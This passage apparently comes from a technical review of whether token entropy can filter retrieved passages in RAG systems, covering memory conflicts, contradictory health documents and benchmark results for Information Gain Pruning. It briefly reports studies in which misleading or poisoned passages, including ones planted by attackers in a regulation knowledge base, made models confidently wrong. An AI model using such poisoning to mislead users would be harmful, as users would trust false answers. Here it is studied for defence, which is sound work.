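The clearest result is that uncertainty fell substantially when a passage corrected a wrong answer. It did not rise when the model kept a wrong answer. When retrieval turned a right answer wrong, average uncertainty rose on TriviaQA, barely changed on Natural Questions and fell on PopQA, though the fall on PopQA was not statistically significant.

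Averages can hide results on single questions, which matter because a filter has to decide passage by passage. For Llama 2 with the same passages, predictive entropy rose as required in 42% to 48% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed, depending on the question set, and in 38% to 67% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong. Chance would give about half. Semantic entropy did worse, rising in 32% to 36% and 29% to 55% of these cases, respectively. Predictive entropy fell as required in 70% to 88% of the cases where a wrong answer turned right.

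Only some of these cases are memory conflicts. The team sorted them by comparing answers with the reference, so an unchanged wrong answer counted as contradicted even if the passage did not mention the fact. In a second version, a classifier judged whether the passage supported or contradicted each answer. TriviaQA then showed a small, non-significant fall from 1.02 to 0.91 instead of the required rise.

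Irrelevant passages lowered average entropy on PopQA, as described earlier, but their effect varied across questions and datasets. For Llama 2, the last row of the table shows almost no change on PopQA among questions whose answer stayed the same, so the fall must come from questions whose answer changed. On TriviaQA, irrelevant passages raised the overall average from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama 2 and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in RAG, also found that adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones made most of its RAG methods less accurate and less certain on two of three task sets.

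The prompts may account for part of these changes. Soudani and colleagues asked for at most ten tokens when they supplied a passage but set no such limit without one. A filter that uses different instructions for its two runs would have the same problem, since the instructions could also change the entropy.

The team also built a correction from the axioms. It multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on whether the two answers agree and how well the passage supports each of them:

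factor = 1.20 − (0.05 · agreement + 0.05 · support for the old answer + 0.90 · support for the new answer)

If the answer is unchanged and the passage fully supports it, the factor is 0.20. If the answers differ and the passage supports neither, it is 1.20. The best version took the support scores from MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a text. For Llama 2, it raised the AUROC of predictive entropy from 0.65 to 0.70 on Natural Questions, from 0.68 to 0.72 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.64 on PopQA. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose more, by 0.06 to 0.09. The gains for Mistral were mostly smaller, and the AUROC of its semantic entropy fell by 0.01 on TriviaQA.

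The formula gives nearly all its weight to how well the passage supports the new answer. The improvement therefore comes mainly from comparing the answer with the passage, which the entropy change does not do. The correction still assumes that the passage is true, so it would lower the uncertainty of a false answer copied from a false passage.

### Misleading passages and confident errors

The greatest risk to a filter is a false passage that makes the model confidently wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested this case in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, first released in August 2025, using passages that GPT-4.1 mini wrote to be plausible but misleading. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Fanar 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 with a correct passage and 15 with a misleading one.

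Misleading passages made uncertainty lower and less varied in all three models, even though they conflicted with answers the models usually got right on their own. This comparison used questions where more than 60% of the answers were right without a passage and fewer than 40% were right with a misleading one. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3. Uncertainty stayed fairly stable in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which was tested only on Natural Questions. Correct passages that turned wrong answers right also lowered uncertainty, so a score based on it would have treated both kinds of passage as helpful.

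This is indirect evidence about token entropy, because Zhou and colleagues' score uses the raw numbers that a model assigns to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The score falls as those numbers grow, so adding the same amount to every number lowers the score but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. The main comparison also averages over the most certain tokens in each answer, which may not include the one that decides the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a result closer to token probabilities from an earlier experiment with dialogues, in which the likelihood of a model's answer could rise when persuasion changed the answer from right to wrong.

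The prompt also weakened the conflict. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a passage, they told the models to answer only from the sources and to say when these were insufficient. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows that such an instruction can completely stop a model from using its stored knowledge. Its model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no context, but declined to answer in all 147 runs when it was given three true but off-topic passages and told to use only the context. Under that instruction, stored knowledge does not compete with a false passage, so one would expect low uncertainty. A filter that scores passages with a similar prompt would suppress the conflict it is meant to measure.

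A model can still be misled under a less strict prompt. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a counterfactual statement in the context reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual relations from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the added text was factual, and even when it was the model's own earlier answer. True and false statements also raised each other's probability. Changes in probability therefore partly reflect the presence of related text, regardless of what it asserts.

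### Why the results differ

A complete switch from the stored answer to the passage's answer may not raise entropy, so the average change in entropy in an experiment depends on how many conflicts leave the model split between the two. The altered passages in *Parameters vs. Context* seem to have produced many splits. Without CK-PLUG, the memory share on Natural Questions ranged from 31% to 56%, so neither source dominated.

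The way the team made those passages may explain this. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier experiments in which models received a contradicting passage. The models ignored the passage about 47% of the time when researchers had swapped one name for another, and followed it about 96% of the time when it was fluent text written for the purpose. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, because the rest of a passage with a swapped name still fits the original answer. One altered passage in *Parameters vs. Context* describes Hurricane Charley as a "Category 21" storm, although the scale ends at 5.

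Zhou and colleagues used fluent misleading passages and analyzed only questions where most of the answers had become wrong. Both choices favor cases where the model switched completely to a new answer, and entropy need not rise in those cases. The model also switched answers in Soudani and colleagues' right-to-wrong cases, but the passages were real retrieved text, most of it presumably true, and many things besides a contradiction could have changed the answers.

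It also matters where entropy is measured. *Parameters vs. Context* measured it at the token that distinguished the two answers, where a conflict should be easiest to see. Soudani and colleagues scored whole sampled answers, which mixes that token with the words around it. The filters described earlier also average over whole answers, so their signal should be weaker than the one found in CK-PLUG's test.

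A real web page with an old population figure is fluent and internally consistent, so it probably resembles the purpose-written passages more than the swapped ones. If so, the experiment that best supports the conflict signal used the passages least like the pages a retriever returns.

### Newer and larger models

Most of these tests used models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 or 2024. The closest test on larger models is in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026), which covers Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen 3 80B. That test covers only supporting documents, using questions that the models answered correctly both with and without them. The paper compared the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in the two conditions. All three models showed clear differences on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require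 several steps. On Natural Questions and PopQA the differences were smaller, and for Gemma 3 they had the opposite sign. If relevant documents do not consistently raise or lower a large model's confidence, a single threshold will be hard to set even without false passages.

Jeripity Venkata tested five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 questions from PopQA. A single sentence before each question contradicted the true answer, for example by naming the wrong director of an obscure film. Claude followed the sentence in 99.1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.6%.

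Models followed the sentence less often when they had already answered the question in the same conversation and then received the sentence as a new source. Claude followed it in 85.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0%. In this setting, all five models followed it less often when the fact was well known. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate fell from 84.6% on the least popular subjects to 53.8% on the most popular.

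A filter's scoring run resembles the first setting, because the generator sees the question with one passage and no earlier answer. The experiment recorded which answer the models gave, but not how confident they were. If they are confident when they give the passage's answer, a false passage will raise entropy little or not at all. A filter could imitate the second setting by putting the generator's own answer before the passage in the prompt. This would make the prompt longer but might reveal more conflicts, mostly for well-known facts, where retrieval is least necessary.

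## Experiments where two passages contradict each other

A scoring run contains one passage, but the final prompt usually contains several, which may contradict each other. Han and colleagues measured token entropy with contradictory passages in the prompt, using the yes/no health questions discussed earlier as an example of faithful but false answers.

The questions come from the benchmark presented in *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 920 items pairs a question with two web pages, one that supports the true answer and one that contradicts it. The pages average 2,347 words and come from the TREC Health Misinformation track, a retrieval contest whose assessors had already judged them. Nobody wrote or altered the pages for the experiment, so they are closer to what a retriever returns than most of the passages in the previous section.

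Han and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on each question under five conditions: no document, the correct document, the incorrect document, and both documents in each order. They told the models to answer only YES or NO, based on the supplied text if there was any. The entropy covers only those two tokens, so it isn't diluted by averaging over other words. The table gives the means over the six models.

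| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Correct first, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect first, then correct | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

The reported figures imply that average confidence with only the incorrect document was between 81% and 88%, about twice the accuracy. In this condition, confidence was also slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was more informative with both documents, though less so than with the correct document alone.

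The 920 items contain only 81 different questions, so they are not 920 independent tests. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would be right more often than the models were, on average, when the incorrect document came first.

### Entropy followed the dominant document

If entropy measured contradiction itself, it would rise whenever a second document contradicted the first. The next table shows the mean change in entropy for each way of adding the other document to a prompt that contains only one.

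| Model | False added after true | False added before true | True added before false | True added after false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.112 | +0.122 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
| Meditron3 8B | +0.110 | +0.136 | 0.000 | +0.026 |
| Phi-4 | +0.075 | +0.132 | −0.028 | +0.029 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.013 | +0.040 | −0.018 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.019 | +0.044 | −0.055 | −0.030 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.181 | +0.186 | −0.033 | −0.029 |
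| Mean | +0.085 | +0.110 | −0.015 | +0.010 |

Adding the false document to the true one raised entropy in every model, whichever came first. Adding the true document to the false one had a much smaller effect, even though the finished prompt contains the same contradiction. When the true document came first, entropy fell in four of the six models. Han and colleagues conclude that uncertainty often tracks which document dominates the answer, and that a model can become more certain as its evidence becomes more contradictory.

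The same figures can be used to compare the two documents, both real web pages, when a model reads each one alone, as it would for a filter. Subtracting the third column from the first gives the entropy with the false document minus the entropy with the true one. The difference is positive for all six models, from 0.03 for Qwen3 4B to 0.21 for Qwen3.5 9B, with a mean of 0.10. On average, a filter that favors low entropy would therefore favor the true document. Zhou and colleagues found low uncertainty with misleading passages, but they selected questions on which the models had switched to a wrong answer, while this average includes every item.

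The result probably depends more on whether a document agrees with the model's memory than on whether it is true. Without documents, the models answered most items correctly, so the true document usually agreed with their stored answer and the false one usually didn't. The average also includes cases with the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues asked two models whether cell phones can cause cancer. The benchmark's answer is "no". Meditron3 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training. The table gives each model's answer, its probability and the resulting entropy.

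| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3 8B | no, 0.74 (0.83 bits) | no, 0.96 (0.24 bits) | no, 0.59 (0.98 bits) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no, 0.72 (0.86 bits) | no, 0.57 (0.99 bits) | yes, 0.87 (0.56 bits) |

The models started from almost the same state and received the same pages. A filter that selects for certainty would keep the correct page with Meditron3 and the incorrect page with Llama.

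### Reversing the documents

All six models that Han and colleagues tested were more accurate when the correct document came first. The accuracy gap averaged 11.1 percentage points and ranged from 2.1 for Qwen3.5 9B, which could be due to chance, to 19.3 for Phi-4. Reversing the order of the documents changed an average of 18.6% of a model's answers, with a range of 11.4% to 25.2%, but average confidence changed by only about one percentage point.

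One item shows that a model can be nearly certain of its answer both before and after such a reversal. The question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the benchmark's answer is "yes". One page recommended exercise because it raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides. The other stated that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol" but strengthens the heart. The two statements could both be true, so this may be one of the conflicts that call for combining sources. To three decimals, Qwen3 8B gave YES a probability of 1.000 with the correct page first and 0.000 with the incorrect page first. Entropy was practically zero both times, so nothing in the output showed that the pages disagreed.

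The single-document runs for this item would also mislead a filter that favors low entropy, because it would rank the incorrect page above the correct one. Without a document, Qwen3 8B already gave YES a probability of 1. The correct page lowered that probability to 0.997, which raised the entropy by about 0.03 bits, while the incorrect page led the model to give NO a probability of 1.

Whether the first position has an advantage depends on the model and the test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o answered 94.5% of the items correctly with the correct document first and 81.1% with it second. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better with the correct document second, and order made almost no difference for Meditron3 8B. Han and colleagues later measured a gap of 7.2 points for Meditron3 8B, possibly because the two teams formatted the prompts differently. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*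 (2026), models were generally more accurate when the source they should have followed came later. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), mainly a study of conflicts between text and images or speech, includes a text-only test in which swapping correct and conflicting text shifted the results by −11.4 to +55.6 points across six combinations, with no consistent direction. A system therefore can't correct for order with one fixed rule.

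### More passages and free-form answers

Earlier work had found that a model's confidence is a poor indicator of disagreement among passages. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that reads up to 100 passages. They took questions the model had answered correctly, replaced the answer with a different name or number in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the passages that mentioned it, and counted how often the probability of the generated answer fell. On Natural Questions, it fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of those passages were changed, and in 50% when half or three quarters were. On TriviaQA, confidence responded weakly, with the share of cases rising from 62% to 74%.

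A further test suggests that this happened because the model gave most of its attention to a few passages. When Chen and colleagues altered every passage except the three with the highest attention, the model still gave the original answer to 69% of the Natural Questions items, although an average of 16.7 passages mentioned that answer. Disagreement among passages that hardly affect the answer can't change its probability much.

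Fusion-in-Decoder is an old design, and a current language model's probabilities may behave differently. The closest recent measurement is in *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B five passages with questions that require combining several facts, then replaced two of the passages with false ones designed to produce a particular wrong answer. The mean probability of the generated tokens rose and varied less, and ten sampled answers to the same question became more alike. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding about dominance, since both false passages directly stated the same answer. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of contradiction, because the three remaining passages may not have contained the true answer. In that case, the model went from having no clear answer to having a false one.

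Other experiments asked models to state their confidence, which is a different signal from token entropy. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt containing one correct passage with a prompt that added two passages supporting wrong answers. Two 8-billion-parameter models stated about the same confidence in both cases, but the added passages increased their calibration error by 31.6% and 35.1%. Adding irrelevant passages instead raised their stated confidence. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a model rated its own answers from 1 to 5 after attackers had planted false passages in the collection. It gave 75% of its answers the top rating, and 61.6% of those were right, compared with 91.4% of top-rated answers when the collection was clean. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.489, where 0.5 is chance.

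GPT-4o also worded its wrong answers more assertively when some passages were false. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) supplied three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false, and graded each answer by hand from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored an average of 1.17 points higher with one false passage than with none, and 1.61 points higher with three. These averages come from only a few dozen wrong answers, and the grading was subjective.

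Models also seldom mention the disagreement. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two incompatible statements in about 1,000 words of text and asked models for a name. Almost every response gave one name without mentioning the other. Without an instruction to answer with only the name, models reported more of the contradictions but still did not mention a large majority.

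### Teaching a system when to abstain

Since confidence alone is a poor guide under conflict, Han and colleagues combined it with a trained detector. For each item, the detector estimates the risk that the model's answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with a confidence above 0.7. Its inputs are the model's confidence, its entropy, the gap between the log-probabilities of YES and NO, and numerical representations of the question and documents. The conflict-aware score is

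score = (1 − α) · confidence − α · risk

with α set to 0.5. The system answers the items with the highest scores and abstains on the rest. Han and colleagues set the cut-offs on training items so that it would answer about 75%, 50% or 25% of them, and then applied those cut-offs to new items.

When the model was given only the incorrect document, abstaining by confidence alone lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points. Accuracy with the combined score was 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points higher than with confidence alone at the three targets. When the model was given both documents, with the incorrect one first, the gains were 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points.

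At the 25% target with the incorrect document, the models answered an average of 22.1% of the items when filtered by the combined score and 38.5% when filtered by confidence alone. Qwen3 4B caused much of the difference. With confidence alone, it answered 78.3% of the items at every target, presumably because so many of its answers had the same maximum confidence that no cut-off could separate them. The combined score still gave a large gain in accuracy for models that answered about as many items under both rules. For example, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B at the 25% target was 63.6% with the combined score and 30.4% with confidence alone.

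These gains may not carry over to a working system, because Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model and condition, using labels that showed which answers were wrong. In the incorrect-only condition, every document is false, so a detector can learn to mark any answer that agrees with its document as wrong. In a working system, the condition is unknown. Repeated questions may also help the detector. The 920 items use only 81 questions, so a question in the test set probably also appeared in training, unless the team kept the training and test questions separate.

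They also trained a version without those labels to predict whether the model's confidence was more than 0.3 lower than with the correct document alone. Its predictions did not identify wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.460 with the incorrect document and 0.581 with both documents and the incorrect one first, compared with 0.718 and 0.725 for the labelled detector and 0.478 and 0.655 for plain confidence. This failure is directly relevant to filters because a drop in confidence between two prompts is closely related to the entropy change.

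Chen and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022. They trained a program to abstain when passages conflicted. It was right in 98.6% of cases when the conflicts came from the same kind of artificial substitution used in its training, but in 13.6% when they arose because a question had several valid readings, and in 28.6% when they were between the 2018 and 2021 editions of Wikipedia. Training on more realistic conflicts transferred better, even with far fewer examples.

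### How accurate a one-passage filter has to be

Han and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how often a filter would have to pick the true document on such questions. Plain RAG would put both documents into the prompt, and its accuracy would be 77.0% if either order is equally likely (the mean of 82.5% and 71.4%). A filter that keeps one document gets 91.6% when it keeps the true one and 42.5% when it keeps the false one. It therefore has to pick the true document about 70% of the time to match plain RAG, and about 81% of the time to match the 82.4% that the models reach with no documents.

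This generously assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to how the model would have answered. A filter based on entropy is likely to choose the false document when the model is confident in the answer that document supports, and then the model will probably give that answer. Han and colleagues report average entropies rather than how often the true document has the lower one, so it isn't clear whether such a filter would choose correctly more than 70% of the time.

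The estimate also shows that a filter could succeed without telling true passages from false ones. A filter that dropped both documents would beat plain RAG by more than five points here, because the models already know most of the answers and half of the documents are false. Any filter that drops a lot of text has the same advantage on a benchmark with familiar questions and many false passages.

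Passage order may also explain some of the gains. Song and colleagues' filter sorts the passages before truncation, so it can change both which passages reach the prompt and their order. In Han and colleagues' test, order alone made an average difference of 11.1 points when two passages conflicted. A fair comparison with plain RAG would therefore include a version that reorders the passages without dropping any.

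Repetition is harder to handle for a filter that scores each passage separately. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes/no questions. A Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer in 63.7% of cases when the documents were independent and in 75.6% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other three models also changed more often with paraphrases. The effect was weaker when the prompt already contained documents on both sides. The filter should give paraphrases of a false page similar scores, so it would tend to keep or drop them together. If it keeps them, they can fill the prompt and outweigh a single true page.

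Measuring entropy on the combined prompt instead would not solve the problem, because the result depends on the order of the passages and can be zero even when they contradict each other, as it was for the cholesterol question. Running the two pages separately does expose the contradiction on that question. Qwen3 8B assigned nearly all its probability to YES with one page and all of it to NO with the other, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is close to its maximum of 1 bit.

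## Benchmark tests of filters that keep passages that make the model more certain

Most of the ideas behind these filters come from two earlier systems. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Araki and colleagues, 2023) presented FilCo, which filters passages sentence by sentence. During training, when the correct answer is available, one version of FilCo divides the model's probability of that answer with a sentence by its probability without the sentence, and picks the sentence with the highest ratio. A second model then learns to make the same picks from the question and passages alone. FilCo shortened the model's input by 44% to 64% and raised scores on six tasks by about three points on average. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, however, a cruder method that chose training sentences by whether they contained the answer worked at least as well as the ratio.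 *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) selects passages without using the correct answer. It retrieves only when the model is uncertain, then tests three passages separately and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain. It measures uncertainty by sampling 20 answers and comparing the model's internal states at the end of each. On samples of 500 questions from three datasets, choosing passages this way raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 1.1 to 2.8 points compared with using the search engine's first result.

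### Scoring and dropping passages

Information Gain Pruning, which Song and colleagues released in January 2026, replaces SeaKR's sampled answers with token entropy. It needs no correct answers and no training. In each of the short scoring runs described in the first section, the program averages the normalised entropy over the tokens:

U = (1/T) Σ Hₜ / log 128

where T is the number of tokens written and Hₜ is the entropy over the 128 most likely candidates for token t. The score of a passage is the entropy change with its sign reversed:

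gain = U(question alone) − U(question with passage)

The filter removes passages whose gain is below the threshold, and truncation then keeps at most one or five of the rest, depending on the budget.

The scoring runs use a short prompt that contains only the question and the passage, if there is one. The final prompt tells the generator to answer using only the documents. Leaving that instruction out of the scoring runs avoids the suppressed memory conflicts described earlier.

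In the stadium example, the passage about Old Trafford lowered the mean entropy from 0.69 to 0.23 bits. With 128 candidates, the maximum entropy is 7 bits, so U falls from 0.098 to 0.032 and the gain is 0.066. The table adds three passages with invented scores.

| Passage | U with passage | Gain | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: names Old Trafford | 0.032 | +0.066 | keep | keep |
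| B: names Wembley | 0.040 | +0.058 | keep | keep |
| C: club history, no stadium named | 0.085 | +0.013 | keep | drop |
| D: lists several grounds the club has used | 0.120 | −0.022 | drop | drop |

At a threshold of 0.05 and a budget of five, the generator receives A and B, which contradict each other. With a budget of one, it receives only A. TruthfulRAG's opposite rule would keep only passage D. Passage C has a small positive gain although it doesn't help. Irrelevant text can lower entropy by itself, so a threshold somewhat above zero is a reasonable precaution.

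The threshold also makes the generator answer without retrieved passages when it is already fairly certain, which greatly affects the results. No gain can exceed the starting value of U, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 drops every passage if U starts below 0.05.

### Results on five question sets

Song and colleagues tested the filter on 41,762 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, SQuAD and AmbigQA. People wrote the SQuAD questions about particular Wikipedia paragraphs, and the AmbigQA questions have several valid readings. The main generator was Qwen2.5 7B, and the passages came from the retrievers BM25, which matches words, and Contriever. The table gives mean F1 over the five sets, with the average number of tokens in the final prompt in brackets. The cross-encoder is a conventional reranker trained on relevance labels.

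| Method | BM25, one passage | BM25, up to five | Contriever, one passage | Contriever, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.221 (217) | 0.288 (837) | 0.189 (210) | 0.236 (808) |
| Reorder with cross-encoder | 0.274 (216) | 0.286 (837) | 0.216 (212) | 0.232 (808) |
| Reorder by gain, drop nothing | 0.249 (216) | 0.288 (837) | 0.203 (211) | 0.234 (808) |
| Filter, threshold 0 | 0.282 (191) | 0.310 (511) | 0.232 (184) | 0.250 (470) |
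| Filter, threshold 0.05 | 0.312 (115) | 0.322 (203) | 0.277 (107) | 0.282 (174) |

With BM25 and five passages, the filter raised F1 from 0.288 to 0.322 and cut the final prompt from 837 tokens to 203. F1 rose on all five sets, with gains ranging from 0.016 on TriviaQA to 0.063 on AmbigQA. The sets are large enough that the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The token counts exclude the scoring runs, in which the generator reads every candidate passage.

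Sorting by gain without dropping anything left F1 at 0.288, so the improvement came from dropping passages. This also addresses the previous section's concern that a filter might succeed because it reorders the passages. Song and colleagues also conclude that reordering is nearly useless at this budget, but their test can't support that. On each set, all the methods that drop nothing have the same average prompt length to a tenth of a token, which would be unlikely if they had picked different passages. The candidate pool seems to have held just five passages, the number the paper gives for a related analysis. If so, a reranker with a budget of five could only reorder the same passages. At a budget of one, where a reranker can choose which passage to include, the cross-encoder raised F1 from 0.221 to 0.274.

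F1 is also an imperfect measure of factual accuracy because it penalises extra words. If the reference is "Old Trafford", the answer "Old Trafford in Manchester" scores 0.67. A prompt that produces shorter answers can therefore raise F1 without making any answer more correct. Song and colleagues list needless explanation among the effects of too many passages.

The results are weak evidence about how these filters handle contradictions. None of the five datasets labels contradictions, and all the passages came from one 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where contradictions are probably less common than on the open web. Song and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the removal of mildly conflicting passages, but they did not count conflicts. AmbigQA comes closest to testing for conflict, since passages about different readings of a question support different answers. However, it scores each answer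 by its best match among the accepted references, so a filter can remove the evidence for all readings but one without lowering the score. The score would therefore not reflect the lost evidence on a question like the one about Toyota's "first" year, where the right response combines several dates.

### The threshold curve

With BM25 and a budget of one passage, mean F1 was 0.249 when the filter sorted by gain and dropped nothing, 0.282 at a threshold of 0, and 0.312 at 0.05. When Song and colleagues varied the threshold more finely, F1 rose on all five sets as the threshold went from negative to slightly positive, peaked near 0.05, and then declined. They attribute the rise to removing unhelpful passages and the decline to losing needed ones.

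Song and colleagues seem to have drawn this curve from the same questions as the main results, so their choice of 0.05 had some benefit of hindsight. The benefit is probably small, because the same value served all five sets. However, 0.05 may not suit another generator, and they recommend searching a narrow range again whenever the generator or the task changes. They also varied the length of the scoring runs and the number of candidate tokens. Length mattered more, as very short runs gave unstable rankings however many candidate tokens were used. Raising either setting beyond a moderate value made little difference.

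An infinitely high threshold would drop every passage, so the far end of the curve represents the generator's score without retrieval. The curve declines after its peak, which shows that some of the passages that passed at 0.05 helped. The size of the full decline would show how much they helped, but the paper reports no score for a prompt without passages.

### Better passages or fewer passages

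The prompts after filtering were so short that many questions must have received no passage. In plain RAG with BM25, going from one passage to five adds 620 tokens, or 155 per passage, so a prompt with no passage would have about 60 tokens. At a threshold of 0.05 and a budget of one passage, the average prompt had 115 tokens. If the passages that passed the filter were of average length, only about 35% of the questions kept one. The same calculation gives an estimate for each set.

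| Question set | Questions that kept a passage (estimate) | F1, plain RAG | F1, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28% | 0.149 | 0.253 |
| TriviaQA | 22% | 0.430 | 0.513 |
| PopQA | 51% | 0.169 | 0.228 |
| SQuAD | 41% | 0.164 | 0.235 |
| AmbigQA | 31% | 0.191 | 0.334 |

With a budget of five, the filter kept an average of about 0.9 passages per question, or roughly 2.6 for each question where it kept any. Those extra passages raised mean F1 only from 0.312 to 0.322.

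The filter may have improved the results either by finding better passages or by keeping poor ones away from a generator that could already answer. Telling these apart requires a run in which the generator gets no passages, which Song and colleagues don't report for any dataset, retriever or generator.

Several of the reported figures suggest that much of the gain came from withholding text. Gains were smallest on PopQA and SQuAD, where the largest shares of questions kept a passage. On TriviaQA, BM25's lead over Contriever at a budget of one shrank from 0.073 under plain RAG to 0.032 with the filter, as one would expect if most answers no longer depended on the retriever. BM25 was also retrieving poor passages. On 2,724 Natural Questions items with relevance labels, its top-ranked passage was labeled relevant only about 5% of the time. The labels are surely incomplete, but a generator that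 mostly receives unhelpful passages will benefit from almost any rule that removes them.

The final prompt may have enlarged this effect. An experiment described earlier showed that its instruction to use only the documents can stop a generator from answering when the documents are off topic. The instruction apparently did not stop the generator from answering when the filter had removed every passage. This happened for 78% of TriviaQA questions, which must have averaged at least 0.37 to produce the overall score of 0.513, even if every other question scored 1. Plain RAG may thus have lost points because the instruction kept the generator from using its memory, while the filter may have gained points because the generator answered from memory when it had no passages.

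Yao and colleagues provide a rough substitute for the missing no-retrieval baseline. They ran Llama 2 7B without retrieval, instructing it to reason step by step, and it scored an F1 of 0.187 on Natural Questions, 0.486 on TriviaQA and 0.136 on SQuAD. On the first two datasets, this older model did better without passages than Qwen2.5 7B did with one BM25 passage. Its TriviaQA score was within 0.03 of the filtered result, so the filter may have achieved little there beyond what leaving out retrieval would. The filtered scores are higher by 0.07 on Natural Questions and 0.10 on SQuAD. Because the models and prompts differ, the comparison can only suggest that the filter's advantage over no retrieval varies by dataset.

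Other evidence suggests that the filter does select useful passages. Song and colleagues repeated the one-passage test on Natural Questions with smaller generators, and Qwen2.5 1.5B with the filter scored higher than the 7B model with plain RAG. A small model has memorized fewer answers, so memory alone is less likely to explain this result, although the plain RAG score it beat was only 0.149.

The relevance labels support the same conclusion. On the labelled items, the filter at a threshold of 0.05 put a relevant passage into the prompt for about 4% of questions, fewer than plain RAG did. But it supplied a passage for only about 28% of questions, and those passages were better than average. Roughly 15% of them were relevant, compared with 5% of BM25's first choices and 9% of the cross-encoder's. These rates are not directly comparable, because the filter selects questions as well as passages,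 while a reranker has to supply a passage for every question.

A simple experiment would show how much each effect contributes. It would compare the full filter with a run that uses no passages and a run that uses the entropy of the question alone to decide whether to retrieve, then takes BM25's first passage. If the latter did as well as the full filter, the passage scores would be adding nothing. Song and colleagues mention two similar variants for deployed systems. One applies the filter only to questions with high starting uncertainty, and the other returns to relevance ranking when too few passages pass. Testing the return to relevance ranking would be especially informative because it would stop the generator from answering most questions without a passage.

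### How well the gain ranks passages

When every question must receive exactly one passage, a filter can improve results only by choosing better passages, not by leaving out retrieval. In that test, sorting BM25's passages by gain raised mean F1 from 0.221 to 0.249. Asking the generator whether each passage was relevant, yes or no, gave 0.248, and the cross-encoder, a small trained reranker, gave 0.274. The methods ranked in the same order with Contriever. Gain is therefore somewhat useful for choosing a passage, about as useful as asking the same generator directly but less useful than the cross-encoder.

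Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, tested the signal more directly. For each question, they compared the generator's mean token entropy when given a document known to contain the answer with its entropy when given a distractor, the retriever's highest-ranked document without the answer. On Natural Questions, entropy was lower with the answer document in 74.7% of cases for Phi-4 and 81.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. On SQuAD, the figures were 89.2% and 84.5%. When a random document replaced the distractor, the Natural Questions figures rose only to 76.2% and 87.2%.

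These rates exceed the roughly 70% that a filter would need to match plain RAG on the previous section's health questions, but this task is easier because a distractor only lacks the answer, while each false health page supports a wrong answer.

Hua and colleagues also partly fixed the dilution caused by averaging over a whole answer. They take the answer the generator wrote with the document, recompute the entropy of the same tokens without the document, and average only over tokens where the two values differ by more than a set amount. This excludes stock phrases and words copied from the question. The change raised the success rate on Natural Questions by 3.2 points for Phi-4 and 0.8 for Qwen. Unlike Information Gain Pruning, the method also avoids comparing two answers of different length and content.

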